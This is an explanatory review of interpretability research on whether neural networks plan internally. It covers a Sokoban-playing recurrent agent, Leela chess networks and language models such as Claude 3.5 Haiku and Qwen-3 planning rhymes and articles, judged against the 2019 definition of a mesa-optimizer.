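
The researchers specified only the first step of the long route, and the network completed the rest. This is good evidence that the agent forms plans and acts on them, two of the three abilities Bush and colleagues required of a planner.

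Their evidence for the third, evaluating plans by their consequences, is weaker because it consists mainly of examples. When a route disappears on meeting a wall, the network may have compared it with other candidates, or it may have had only one plan, which it repairs as problems arise.

Bush and colleagues also examined the network after every million steps of early training. The more accurately their probes could decode its plans, the more additional levels it solved when they gave it five extra steps of computation. The arrows also predicted the agent's later moves more accurately over those five steps. This partly answers the commenter's question, because the extra time improves the plan itself and not just some unspecified feature of the position.

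### Fifty moves ahead

Taufeeque and colleagues trained their own DRC, which has 1.29 million parameters, and used similar probes on much harder levels. Their probe predicted more than 90% of box movements 50 steps before they happened.

The researchers made the smallest edit that would cause the probe to read a different direction for a box. On 24,000 positions from hard levels, the box went in the new direction 49% of the time. The network often failed to follow edits that would have made the level unsolvable, such as pushing a box against a wall it later had to come away from. The researchers therefore also tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked, which raised the figure to about 82%. Allowing three attempts is generous, but it is fairer to a network that avoids obvious mistakes.

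Once the researchers stopped editing, the network usually dropped the imposed plan and formed a better one. They warned that this may partly be a side effect of their method, because they edited only one square and the memory for the other squares still contained the old plan.

Giving the network six thinking steps increased its success rate on medium-difficulty levels by 4.7%. On the levels that it solved only with these steps, the network was too greedy without them. It put the first box on a target about four steps earlier, which could block the other boxes.

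The researchers also noticed that the agent sometimes walked in a circle before it touched any box. Each step of this *pacing* loses 0.1 points, but finishing a level earns 10. Four steps of pacing therefore make up for the 0.4 points they lose if they prevent a fatal mistake just once in 25 levels.

Several experiments support the explanation that the network paces to gain time:

- Six thinking steps at the start of a level removed about 75% of the cycles that would have occurred in the first five steps.
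- On hard levels, the plans were worse than usual when a cycle began. Their accuracy then improved by 0.96 percentage points per step, compared with 0.60 at similar times in other levels.
- When the researchers trained new networks that could stand still at a lower cost than moving, the networks replaced many of the circular walks with standing still. The total time they spent in cycles hardly changed.

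Training did not reward the network for thinking, but the network learned to make wasted moves that gave it more time to compute. This is impressive whether or not the network uses that time to search. A probe for this pacing did little better than chance, so the network may not represent that it is stalling.

### Why the researchers doubted that it searched

Despite this, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded with low confidence that the network does not generate several plans, evaluate them and pick the best. They saw one plan replace another, but did not find two plans present at once or a mechanism for choosing between them.

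The researchers had two further reasons. One was that they failed to find separate values for competing plans. The network has an output called the *critic*, which estimates future reward and helps with training but is not used to choose moves. A probe given the whole board could predict the critic's estimate almost perfectly. That probably only required counting the squares on the planned route, since the route's length largely determines the remaining reward. The researchers also trained a probe to predict the estimate from individual squares and looked for a pattern that distinguished one plan from another, but found none.

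The other reason came from comparing the network with A\*, a standard search algorithm. A\* always continues from the position with the lowest sum of moves made so far and estimated moves remaining. The researchers' version estimated the remaining moves by adding up each box's distance from its nearest target, so a box two columns and three rows away contributed five. If the DRC worked like A\*, it should need more thinking steps on levels where A\* had to explore more positions. The researchers found almost no such relationship.

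This comparison provides little evidence about search in general. The number of positions A\* explores depends heavily on how it estimates the remaining distance, so different levels would be hard for a network that estimated it differently. Taufeeque and colleagues acknowledged this.

The probes may also have missed the alternatives because the researchers trained them to predict what the agent would eventually do, not to detect routes that the network considered and then rejected.

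### How the network builds and abandons a route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting learned search*, went beyond probes and studied the weights of the same network. They inspected all 96 channels and worked out what most of them represent. Twenty represent the future paths of boxes, ten the path of the agent, and 29 a combination of directions. They call these 59 *path channels*. A high value in a "box down" channel at some square means the agent will push a box down from there. Of the other 37 channels, eight mark objects such as targets, eight carry the agent's next move, and 21 have no clear meaning.

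Sometimes two boxes must pass through the same square in different directions. The network handles this with separate channels for the near and the more distant future. The long-term channel holds the second push until the agent has made the first, and then the information moves to a short-term channel.

When the researchers erased what the path channels had carried over from earlier steps, the success rate fell by 58%, compared with 11% when they did the same to the other 37 channels. They no longer needed a trained probe to read the plan, and directly editing the box channels changed the agent's move 86% of the time, slightly more often than the best-case edits with probes.

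The algorithm that uses these channels works roughly as follows:

1. The weights that read the board create short pieces of path at the boxes, the targets and the agent.
2. Other weights, which the researchers call *plan extension kernels*, lengthen each piece. If the "box right" channel is active at one square, the forward kernel activates it at the next square to the right. A backward kernel does the reverse, building a path from a target toward a box.
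3. A further set of kernels adds turns. They are weaker than the kernels for straight lines, so a path tends to continue straight until something stops it.
4. A path stops growing when it reaches a target or an obstacle. When the two ends meet, the box has a route.
5. The network copies the box's route into the agent's channels, shifted by one square because the agent has to stand behind the box. It then extracts the next move.

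The extension kernels encode where a box ends up when the agent pushes it, which is a simple form of what planning researchers call a *transition model*. The training method didn't require the network to learn one.

The same kernels also remove bad routes. In one large test level, a path growing backward from a target reached a junction where it could go straight or turn. It went straight, hit a wall, turned, and hit another wall. The second wall produced a strong negative value, which the kernels passed back along the path just as they had passed positive values forward. The path faded as far back as the junction, and the other branch grew from there until it reached the box.

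To confirm this, the researchers changed the negative values near the wall to positive ones. The network no longer backed up and drew a route straight through the wall. They made similar edits at many positions from 512 levels. The edits stopped the path from fading in 85% of cases for the long-term channels and 49% for the short-term ones, where negative values also have other uses.

### How it chooses between routes

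The researchers also found a mechanism for choosing between directions, which the 2024 study had looked for but not found. At each square, the short-term channels for each direction reinforce themselves and inhibit those for the other directions, so the strongest suppresses the rest.

In a simplified version of this process, suppose a box could go down or right, with activations of 0.6 for down and 0.5 for right. In each round, the stronger direction gains half the difference between them and the weaker one loses the same amount, so the difference doubles.

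| Round | Down | Right | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.80 |

The researchers tested the real network on a level they built with two equally good routes. Both routes appeared in its activations at first, but one suppressed the other within a couple of steps. When the researchers removed the connections between the two channels, both routes stayed active. So the network represents competing plans at the same time and has a mechanism for selecting one.

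The path activations don't reflect a route's length, even though the reward penalizes every step and a longer route should therefore have a lower value. The network usually takes the shorter route because the two ends of a shorter route meet sooner. If each end grows by one square per round, a route of seven squares is complete after four rounds and a route of 13 squares after seven, by which time the network has usually settled on the shorter one.

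The researchers tested this by writing two partly finished routes of those lengths into the network's memory. When each route had two squares left to fill, the network chose the longer one, because that route arrived along a straight line and so with a higher activation. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter one had two, the network chose the shorter one.

### Judging the network by the 2019 definition

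*Interpreting learned search* claims to settle "whether or not agentic mesa-optimizers exist", concluding that they do. The word "agentic" excludes transformers that fit lines to data in their prompts. *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, slides by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues for a 2026 conference talk, also calls the network a concrete example of a mesa-optimizer, but claims to have identified only "sort of a value function". The network satisfies some parts of Hubinger and colleagues' definition of a mesa-optimizer much better than others.

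The network clearly has a space of options, namely the routes that boxes could take. It works on each box separately and combines the results, with some competition between neighbouring pieces of path, but it doesn't consider complete plans for the board. This may be why it can fail in surprisingly simple ways. In one level from the 2024 study, it tries indefinitely to put two boxes on the same target, a plan that a program evaluating whole solutions would reject at once.

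The network also searches, in a reasonable sense of the word. It extends several partial routes, drops those that lead into walls and commits to one of the rest. The low-confidence finding of 2024 therefore no longer looks right. Even if the process is just a signal spreading across a grid, it can still count as search, because many textbook search algorithms work in much the same way. Breadth-first search, for instance, explores outward in all directions until it reaches the goal, and finds a shortest path without scoring any paths.

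The hardest requirement to satisfy is an explicitly represented objective. The best candidate is the strength of the path activations, which rises near targets, falls near walls and determines which route the network chooses. But these activations are also the plan, so the network has no separate record of how good a plan is. A path's strength also depends on how straight it is and how soon it connects, and the competition between directions slightly favours some over others, such as "down" over "right". The researchers describe a plan's effective value as the result of an equilibrium.

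The Sokoban network still fits the definition of mesa-optimization more closely than the small regression transformers do, since they need not represent their total error anywhere. In the Sokoban network, a measurable quantity determines which candidate the network chooses, and changing that quantity changes the choice. It seems fair to call the network a mesa-optimizer if an objective can be spread over the whole mechanism of choice, but not if the objective has to be a scoring rule that researchers could isolate and read.

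Wentworth's idea of replacing a network's goal suggests a further test. Researchers could edit the channels that mark targets so that they mark an empty floor square instead, and see whether the network plans a competent route to that square.

### Heuristics and a helpful architecture

Critics of the 2019 definition had expected trained networks to use messy heuristics, perhaps with parts of search algorithms mixed in. The Sokoban network largely fits that description. Its paths tend to grow toward boxes and targets, but only when these are within 10 to 15 squares of each other. The agent sometimes switches between boxes to save steps, and the researchers can't explain when it does so. Moving the agent or an obstacle slightly can change the chosen plan for no apparent reason.

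Yet the core of the algorithm is compact and general, with the same few kernels working at every square. The researchers also found similar path channels, extension kernels and competition between directions in four more networks that they trained from different random starting points. In the original network, the competition appeared after about 19 million training steps, less than 1% of the total.

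The core also works on some boards much larger than any in training. On zigzag levels, the network solved boards up to 15 by 15 and failed on larger ones, because activations fade as a path gets longer. Multiplying the weights that maintain the network's memory by 1.2 let it solve zigzags up to 25 by 25. Researchers who had found only a large collection of rules of thumb would probably not have known which weights to change. With a factor of 1.4 on a 40-by-40 board, however, the plan got stuck in a loop and the other activations became chaotic.

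The architecture partly explains why the network learned to plan. It has no built-in planner, but its memory is laid out like the board, and it applies the same rule at every square and repeats that rule many times. Those are nearly ideal conditions for learning to extend a path one square at a time, and the LSTM without the board layout did much worse. Even sceptics had also named Sokoban among the games favourable to search. The researchers caution that a transformer, or the same network in another game, might learn a different algorithm.

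The group published a revised version of this work in 2026 as *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, a title that no longer mentions search or a value function. Another follow-up, *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026), investigated how many layers such networks need. Agents with a memory based on the DRC did best in Sokoban with two to four layers, while agents without memory benefited from more. A shallower agent started behind a deeper one but caught up within a few moves, as one would expect if it continued the same planning computation from one move to the next.

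Repetition helps a network plan, but it may not be essential. Taufeeque and colleagues' 2024 study included a ResNet, which has no memory and uses each layer only once per move. A probe could still predict its box movements 50 steps ahead with about 80% accuracy. The plan formed mainly in the early and middle layers, and the network had to rebuild it on every move. So the argument that gradient descent can't assemble a multi-step procedure from separate layers looks too strong, at least for forming plans. Nobody has analyzed the ResNet in the same detail, so it could form a plan without comparing it with alternatives.

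## Look-ahead in chess networks

Chess is harder to plan in than Sokoban because the opponent may answer each move in several ways. In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues suggested that a straightforward DQN agent would plausibly have to perform something like a tree search internally to play chess well, which would make it a mesa-optimizer. A DQN agent is a network that learns by reinforcement learning to estimate how good each available action is. In a footnote, they add that their claim assumes reasonable limits on computation, presumably because a large enough network could store good moves instead of working them out. Networks now play strong chess without external search, and researchers have looked inside some of them.

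### Strong play without external search

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess engine modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero. It normally combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores the most promising lines of play most often. The network's policy output gives every legal move a probability, and its value output predicts the result of the game. Without the search, Leela can play the move with the highest probability, which takes one forward pass of the network.

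Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to imitate Stockfish, an engine that relies heavily on search. They had Stockfish score every legal move in positions from 10 million online games, which produced 15.3 billion scores. To choose a move, the transformer predicts a score for each legal move in a separate forward pass, and a short program picks the move with the highest score. This procedure is a one-move search designed by engineers. Any deeper search would have to happen inside the forward passes.

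They also ran a tournament between engines with and without search:

| Player | Searches while playing | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues' transformer | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Leela, policy only | No | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value only | No | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela with 400 search simulations | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per legal move | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

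These are Elo ratings, so the difference between two players' ratings predicts their results against each other. Leela with search is rated 566 points above its policy alone, so it should score about 96% in a match between them.

The transformer reached a rating of 2895 against humans in fast games on the website Lichess, which Ruoss and colleagues call grandmaster level. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) think the evidence in support of that label is too weak, because online ratings tend to be high and nobody has tested these networks in slow games (*Beyond Search-Imitation*). But the networks clearly play well by the standards of most human players.

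Both networks were trained on the output of programs that search, so neither is quite the agent that Hubinger and colleagues imagined. Leela's policy learned to match how often a tree search visited each move. Miłosz and colleagues came closer by further training a Leela network through games against itself without search, although the network had first learned by imitating search. The share of checkmates in four moves that it solved rose from 77% to 81%, while its playing strength stayed about the same or rose slightly.

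### Looking two moves ahead

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied a Leela policy network with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. The network has a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, and the score for a move depends only on the final activations at the two squares the piece moves between. They therefore guessed that the network stores information about future moves on the squares those moves involve.

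The researchers tested for look-ahead in positions where it would be most useful. They started with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess, each with a single winning move. They discarded a puzzle if a much smaller Leela network gave any of the player's correct moves a probability above 10%, or if the full network gave any of them a probability below 50%. They also required the opponent's reply to be fairly predictable. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

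In one example, White moves a knight to g6, and Black's only legal reply is to capture it. White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn as a move, so the rook move is the third, and giving up the knight makes sense only because of it.

For each puzzle, the researchers made an altered board by adding, removing or moving one piece. They chose changes that spoiled the winning move but hardly affected the small network's output. Then they ran the full network on the original board and replaced its activations at one square, in one layer, with those from the altered board.

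In layer 10, doing this to the square where the third move would land reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 13%. The largest effect in each puzzle from any other square, excluding the altered square and the first move's landing square, averaged only 0.55, which would lower 50% to 37%. The altered square mattered most in early layers, the third move's landing square in middle layers, and the first move's landing square in the final layers.

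An attention head in layer 12 seems to carry information from the landing square of the third move back to that of the first. It has 4,096 attention weights, one for each pair of squares. Setting only the weight between those two landing squares to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Setting the other 4,095 to zero together had a much smaller effect.

Jenner and colleagues also found heads whose attention follows the moves of a particular piece: 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. In puzzles with longer solutions, they took the heads matching the piece that makes the third move and blocked them from carrying information out of that move's landing square. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. The network apparently computes which moves a piece could make from a square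 it hasn't reached yet.

Finally, the researchers trained a probe to predict where the third move would land, given the landing square of the first. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on an untrained copy of the network. The small network had failed to find these moves, so they probably weren't obvious from the position.

This is strong evidence that the network represents a future move and uses it to choose its current one. The researchers don't claim that this happens in every position, and they say they didn't test whether the network compares different lines of play.

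"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" (Jenner et al., 2024) draws little on the concept of mesa-optimization. It examines whether networks learn algorithms or rely on heuristics, and mentions mesa-optimization only near the end, where it suggests the chess network Leela as a possible test bed for the risks Hubinger et al. described in 2019.

### Longer lines and other positions

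*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) studied the same network on solutions of up to seven moves, counting both players' turns. The fifth move affected the network's choice in most kinds of puzzle. The seventh seems to be about the limit, since a probe for it did only slightly better than one on an untrained network.

The results depended strongly on the type of position. Cruz sorted puzzles by which of the three moves land on the same square. The head in layer 12 mattered most when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved and the player's next move landed elsewhere, as in the knight sacrifice. When all three moves landed on different squares, no single head mattered much. In 83% of Jenner and colleagues' puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, compared with 47% before filtering. Their average results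 therefore describe sacrifices better than chess in general.

The same head also had a larger role in puzzles that end in checkmate, while another head in layer 12 was more active in the others.

Cruz also found that the first of these heads responds to the same pattern of captures whether it occurs at the start of a line or several moves later. This could mean that the network has a general procedure for looking ahead, or that it has learned to detect a common type of sacrifice. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

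### When the network drops the right move

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) showed in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* that even successful look-ahead doesn't always determine the network's move. They worked out which move the same network would choose if the layers after a given point contributed nothing. With nothing contributed after layer 10, its play had a rating of 1082, compared with 2268 for the whole network.

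In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer preferred the correct move but the network's final output was a different one. Look-ahead still seemed to work in these puzzles. Probes found the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles the network solved. Cutting the link between the two landing squares still made the correct move less likely. Most of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead.

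Sandmann and colleagues suspected that late layers generally favor safety. When they steered the activations in layer 13 to place less weight on the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of these puzzles. The training procedure probably didn't teach the network to reject the solutions, since the search used in training preferred the correct move in 99.4% of the puzzles.

A newer and larger Leela network can make a simpler mistake. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) describe a position in which White can checkmate immediately by capturing a pawn with the queen. The network gave this move a probability of 28.8% and another capture 35.8%. Removing a white pawn that plays no part in the checkmate raised the winning move's probability to 91.7%. A search one move deep would find the checkmate with or without that pawn.

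Such failures are rare. Lin and colleagues report that the network solves 99.6% of mate-in-one puzzles, 89.0% of mate-in-three puzzles and 70.7% of mate-in-five puzzles. The decline with depth does little to distinguish a limited search from a set of heuristics, because longer solutions should be harder for both.

### What tree search would look like

Following one line of play is different from searching a tree. Suppose a player can choose between two moves, and the opponent has two possible replies to each. The numbers show how good the resulting positions are for the player:

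| Move | After the first reply | After the second reply | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +5 | −3 | −3 |
| B | +1 | +2 | +1 |

The opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the player, so each move is worth the lower of its two numbers, and B is better. A player who considered only the first reply to A would see +5 and choose A.

To show that a network searches like this, researchers would need to find representations of several candidate moves and a value for each, then show that the network chooses by comparing those values. Editing the values would be a good test. If the network searches, changing −3 to +3 should make it switch to A, but changing +5 to +9 should make no difference, because the opponent would never allow that position. A network that merely adds up encouraging signs for each move would respond to both edits.

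There is good evidence for the first requirement. Cruz found 609 puzzles in which the network had two main candidates for the first move, each leading to a different third move. Disrupting the third move of one line often made the first move of the other line more likely. The network therefore seems to look ahead along both lines at once.

If one move becomes more likely when another move's score falls, that doesn't show that the network compares them, because probabilities have to add up to one. If two moves each have a score of 2, each gets a probability of 50%. Lowering one score to 1 raises the other move's probability to 73%, even if nothing inside the network compared the two. Picking the move with the highest score is a kind of comparison, but every network that picks its output this way makes it, including networks that only recognize images.

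Lin and colleagues found little interaction between candidate moves before the output. They broke the network's computation into simpler components, called features, and identified the 100 that most affected each of its two top-ranked moves. On average, only about 7% of the features in the two sets combined appeared in both. In positions where the network strongly favoured one move, removing a feature changed later features for the same move by 67% on average, but those for the other move by only 2%. Their method reproduces the network's computation imperfectly, so it may have missed some shared parts. Still, the results suggest that the network assesses moves separately and in parallel. This is compatible with a search that compares scores only at the end, but each score would then have to account for the opponent's best reply.

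There is much less evidence that the network uses the opponent's reply when choosing a move. Jenner and colleagues found that the square of the reply was not unusually important, and Cruz found no significant direct role for the reply in any type of puzzle where it could be measured separately. Probes can read the reply from the activations, so the network may use it indirectly. The puzzles are also poorly suited to this question because the researchers chose ones with predictable replies, so the network rarely had to compare possible replies.

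The policy also doesn't seem to choose moves by the values of the positions they lead to. In 97% of the puzzles where the network dropped the correct solution, its value output rated the position after the correct move higher than the one after the move it played. In Ruoss and colleagues' tournament, Leela's rating was 126 points higher when it chose moves by comparing the values of the positions after every legal move than when it used its policy. If the policy already made that comparison internally, making it externally should have helped less.

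Competing routes suppress each other in the Sokoban network, so researchers have found something closer to a learned search there than in Leela. Nobody seems to have found a similar mechanism for choosing between lines of play in a chess network.

### The 2019 remark and the case for heuristics

Hubinger and colleagues' remark now looks too strong if "something like a tree search" means comparing branches that allow for different replies. Researchers have found look-ahead inside networks that play well without external search, but they have not found tree search. The remark is more plausible if it means only that such a network would have to consider future moves.

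One defense of mesa-optimization is that both networks learned from search, so search may still have been necessary to discover good moves. But this also means that much of the computation happened during training. Hubinger and colleagues had described this alternative to searching during play and thought it didn't scale to chess. It has scaled further than they expected, although adding search still makes Leela much stronger.

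Hobbhahn and Peigné had predicted that chess networks would use heuristics that share some features with search. That is a good description of a network that looks ahead mainly in certain kinds of sacrifice and whose preference for safety sometimes outweighs what the look-ahead finds. The prediction also fits a 2026 finding by Miłosz and colleagues that training a network only on puzzles greatly improved its puzzle-solving but lowered its rating in games by about 260 points. Skill in the positions where look-ahead is easiest to find is therefore only part of what makes these networks strong.

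The other result comes from Maia-3, a network that imitates human players and takes a skill rating as an input. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, raised this rating from 700 to 2500 and found that attention heads in later layers became more important. The shift was about the same for checkmates in one, two and three moves, although one might expect a larger shift for longer checkmates if the extra skill came from searching further ahead. It was largest for knight forks, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once. This is weak evidence about Leela, because Maia-3 learned to copy human moves and the average depth of its computation is a crude measure of search.

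Hobbhahn and Peigné's prediction was too loose for these results to test it rigorously. It would be strong evidence against the prediction if a network passed the editing test above, changing its move when researchers edited the value of the opponent's best reply but not when they edited the values of the other replies.

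## Planning ahead in language models

A language model can often write a good sentence without planning ahead, but rhyming verse is harder to write this way because the last word of a line has to fit both the rhyme and the sense. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used rhyme to look for planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They found the best-known evidence that a model trained on ordinary text can represent a future word and choose earlier words to lead to it.

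### A rhyme word at the line break

The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, asked the model for a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They expected to find that it had improvised, combining sound and meaning to produce "rabbit" only when it reached the last word.

The model's neurons are hard to interpret because they tend to respond to many unrelated things. To trace where the word came from, the researchers trained a substitute network, called a *transcoder*, to reproduce the neurons' output using 30 million features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many respond to one recognizable concept. The researchers could then calculate how much each feature contributed to later features and to the model's output.

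Much of the computation behind "rabbit" happened at the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line. There, features for the sound at the end of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit", which later made the model more likely to write "rabbit".

The substitute model only approximates the original, so the researchers checked the explanation by editing the original. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". Tracing had shown that the "rabbit" features promoted the word "like", which sets up a comparison with an animal. Without those features, the rest of the line also changed to lead up to "habit". In a similar test, the researchers suppressed both candidates and added a feature for "green", trying this edit at each position in turn. It affected the last word only when they made it at the line break.

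When researchers added the features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems, the model ended its line with the added word in 70% of cases. For example, after "The silver moon casts its gentle light", adding the "green" feature produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

This is convincing evidence that the model can plan a rhyme, but it doesn't show how often the model does so. The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, perhaps because the substitute network lacked the right features. They also reported that their method gave satisfying explanations for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose successful cases to present.

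It is also unclear whether the model compares its options. Lindsey and colleagues describe it as considering several alternatives, because the features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active together. But, as with rival chess moves, suppressing one candidate can let another take its place even if the two were never compared. Lindsey and colleagues report no mechanism for rhymes comparable to the one researchers have traced in the Sokoban network, where competing routes suppress each other.

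### Planning an accountant

Emmanuel Ameisen, one of the researchers on the Haiku study, then worked with Michael Hanna on a stricter definition and a set of open models. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, say that a model engages in *latent planning* if it has an internal representation of a future word or concept that meets two conditions:

- **Forward planning:** the representation causes the model to produce that word or concept later, beyond the next word.
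- **Backward planning:** it also causes the model to write a context that the word fits.

The second condition rules out cases that only look like planning. A model that reads "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", and suppressing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. But the next word is "is", which would be right for any capital. "Austin" has no influence on the choice of "is", so the model meets the first condition but not the second.

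The main example is the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is". The answer is "accountant", but the model first has to write an article. To choose "an" over "a", it needs some information about the noun that follows. In Qwen-3 14B, a model with 14 billion parameters, features for "accountant" were active at the word "is". These features activated others that promote "an", and the model wrote "an".

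Hanna and Ameisen collected 458 such descriptions, of which 105 call for "an". A model that always wrote "a" would therefore be right 77% of the time, so the informative measure is how often a model writes "an" when it should. They tested five sizes of Qwen-3:

| Parameters | Writes "an" when it should |
|---|---|
| 0.6 and 1.7 billion | Never |
| 4 and 8 billion | Sometimes, and more often in the larger model |
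| 14 billion | More than 80% of the time |

Even the smallest models could usually name the right noun after the researchers supplied the right article, so the smaller models' problem wasn't vocabulary. A related task made this clearer. When asked how many dogs remain after four out of five leave, small models produced sentences like "there are 1 dog". They could do the subtraction, but its result did not affect the verb that came before it.

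The researchers then edited the planning features. Switching them off made the models worse at writing "an". Multiplying them by five corrected many of the mistakes, but multiplying randomly chosen features did not. Neither edit to the planning features had much effect on answers that called for "a", the default.

The "accountant" feature promotes "an" mostly through intermediate features, rather than directly because the two words often occur together. When Hanna and Ameisen boosted the planning features while holding the model's other features fixed, most of the benefit disappeared. They also note that the same features appear before "is 1 dog left", which is harder to explain by supposing that the model treats a phrase like "an accountant" as one long word.

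This is still planning on a very small scale, since the model only has to choose one short word correctly before it reaches its target. The planning also didn't fully carry over to Spanish, where the models had to choose between "el" and "la". None of them wrote "la" in more than 60% of the cases that called for it, and they had few planning features on that task.

### Couplets in Qwen-3

Planning a rhyme requires a model to prepare further ahead, and the Qwen-3 models mostly didn't do this. The largest rhymed about 60% of the time, or 80% counting near-rhymes such as "craze" and "page". Hanna and Ameisen found that the rhyme has little influence on how the model begins the second line. Near the end of that line, features that detect the approaching line break cause the model to attend back to the last word of the first line and copy features for its sound. These then promote a rhyming word.

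Editing the sound features at the end of the first line changed the rhyme, so the models satisfied the first condition. When given the features for another couplet's rhyme, Qwen-3 14B produced that rhyme about 40% of the time. The edit also changed some words in the middle of the second line.

The researchers tested whether those words set up the new rhyme by removing the last word from each edited line and each original line. They then had the model complete both versions while steering it toward the new rhyme. If the edited lines suited that rhyme better, the model should have produced it more often when completing them. It produced the rhyme about equally often with both, so there was little sign of backward planning.

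The larger models showed some planning over a few words. One feature promoted "night" before the model wrote "in the night". When the researchers activated features like this in the middle of children's stories, the models sometimes produced whole phrases that led up to the target word, such as "had a recurring dream". But even in Qwen-3 14B, only about 10% of the outputs contained the target word, made sense and had changed to accommodate it.

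### Twenty-three open models

In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reached a much more positive conclusion. They report implicit planning in all 23 open models they tested, which had 1 to 32 billion parameters, and call it a universal mechanism.

Their method doesn't need a transcoder. To change a rhyme from "-ing" to "-ight", they averaged the model's activations at the end of many lines with each rhyme, then subtracted the "-ing" average from the "-ight" average. They multiplied the difference by 1.5 and added it at one position, the end of a new first line. Gemma2 9B had originally followed "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". After the edit, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

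In most models, the edit produced the new rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymed. To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word of the second line and asked the model to supply one without seeing the first line. The model then had no rhyme to match, so it should choose a word with the intended sound only if the remaining words lead there. All the models did so more often than chance. They recovered the new rhyme from steered lines about as reliably as they recovered the original rhyme from ordinary lines.

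They found a similar effect in question answering. When they steered a model from "an eye" toward "heart", it wrote "a" more often, before it reached the noun. But the test always paired a noun that takes "an" with one that takes "a", so the difference between the averages could also contain information about the article itself. A smaller experiment on Gemma3 27B handled that problem better. In one example, they asked how many keys remain when four out of seven are lost, and steered the model toward "is 1". It then wrote "is" 93% of the time and "1" 58% of the time. When they gave it the word "is" without steering, it never went on to write "1". In that example, the steering must therefore have changed the number as well as the verb, though across all the questions it changed the number less than 10% of the time.

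These models seem to plan mainly for a sound, not a particular word. When Maar and colleagues tried to steer the models between "night" and "light", which rhyme, the probability of either word moved by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B. They suggest that planning for a specific word may require a larger model, such as Haiku.

### Information at the line break

Haiku's planned words appeared at the line break, so Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, looked for planning there in models from three families, with up to 70 billion parameters. They trained linear probes to predict the rhyme word the model would write, usually about eight words or word-pieces later. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break did clearly better than one at the first word of the new line. In ordinary text, probes predicting eight steps ahead did no better than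 guessing from word frequencies.

To test whether the models use this information, Ma and Rui replaced the activations at one position with those from a line that ended in a different word, for example "fear" instead of "fright". They then counted how often the second line rhymed with the new word:

| Model | Activations replaced at the last word | Activations replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
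| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Of the 14 models Ma and Rui tested, only Gemma-3-27B made much use of the rhyme information at the line break. Around layer 30 of 62, the position where an edit changes the rhyme shifts from the last word to the line break. Ma and Rui traced most of this transfer to five attention heads. The exact percentages are uncertain because they come from only five pairs of prompts, but the gap between Gemma-3-27B and the other models is very large.

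Hanna and Ameisen found a similar result in stories. Probes could predict which animal some models were about to introduce, but replacing all the activations at the end of the prompt with those from another prompt made the model switch to the other prompt's animal less than 10% of the time. A "small, curious fox" could just as well have been a small, curious mouse, so writing the description required little planning for the animal. Papers that treat a successful probe as proof of planning therefore claim too much.

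### Planning and improvising in code

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, a model with two billion parameters. It wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". This is a good answer, but the researchers found no sign that the model had planned it. Features for "habit" affected the output only at the final position.

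They say a model is planning if an internal feature promotes a specific future word-piece, and if suppressing that feature early changes the next word-piece and at least one between it and the future one, and removes the future one from the output. If the feature matters only immediately before its word-piece appears, they call it improvisation.

They applied these criteria to 60 short programming problems that the model could solve. They could classify 24 of them, and found that the model planned on 13 and improvised on 11. They excluded ambiguous cases, such as those where a future word-piece already appeared in the prompt or an edit turned the output into nonsense.

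In one problem, the model had to compute tetrahedral numbers, which count the balls in a triangular pyramid. The formula is n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6. A feature that promotes "2" was active while the model was writing the first parenthesis. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model wrote a different program that didn't use the formula and gave wrong answers. They concluded that the model had been planning the 2 in (n + 2).

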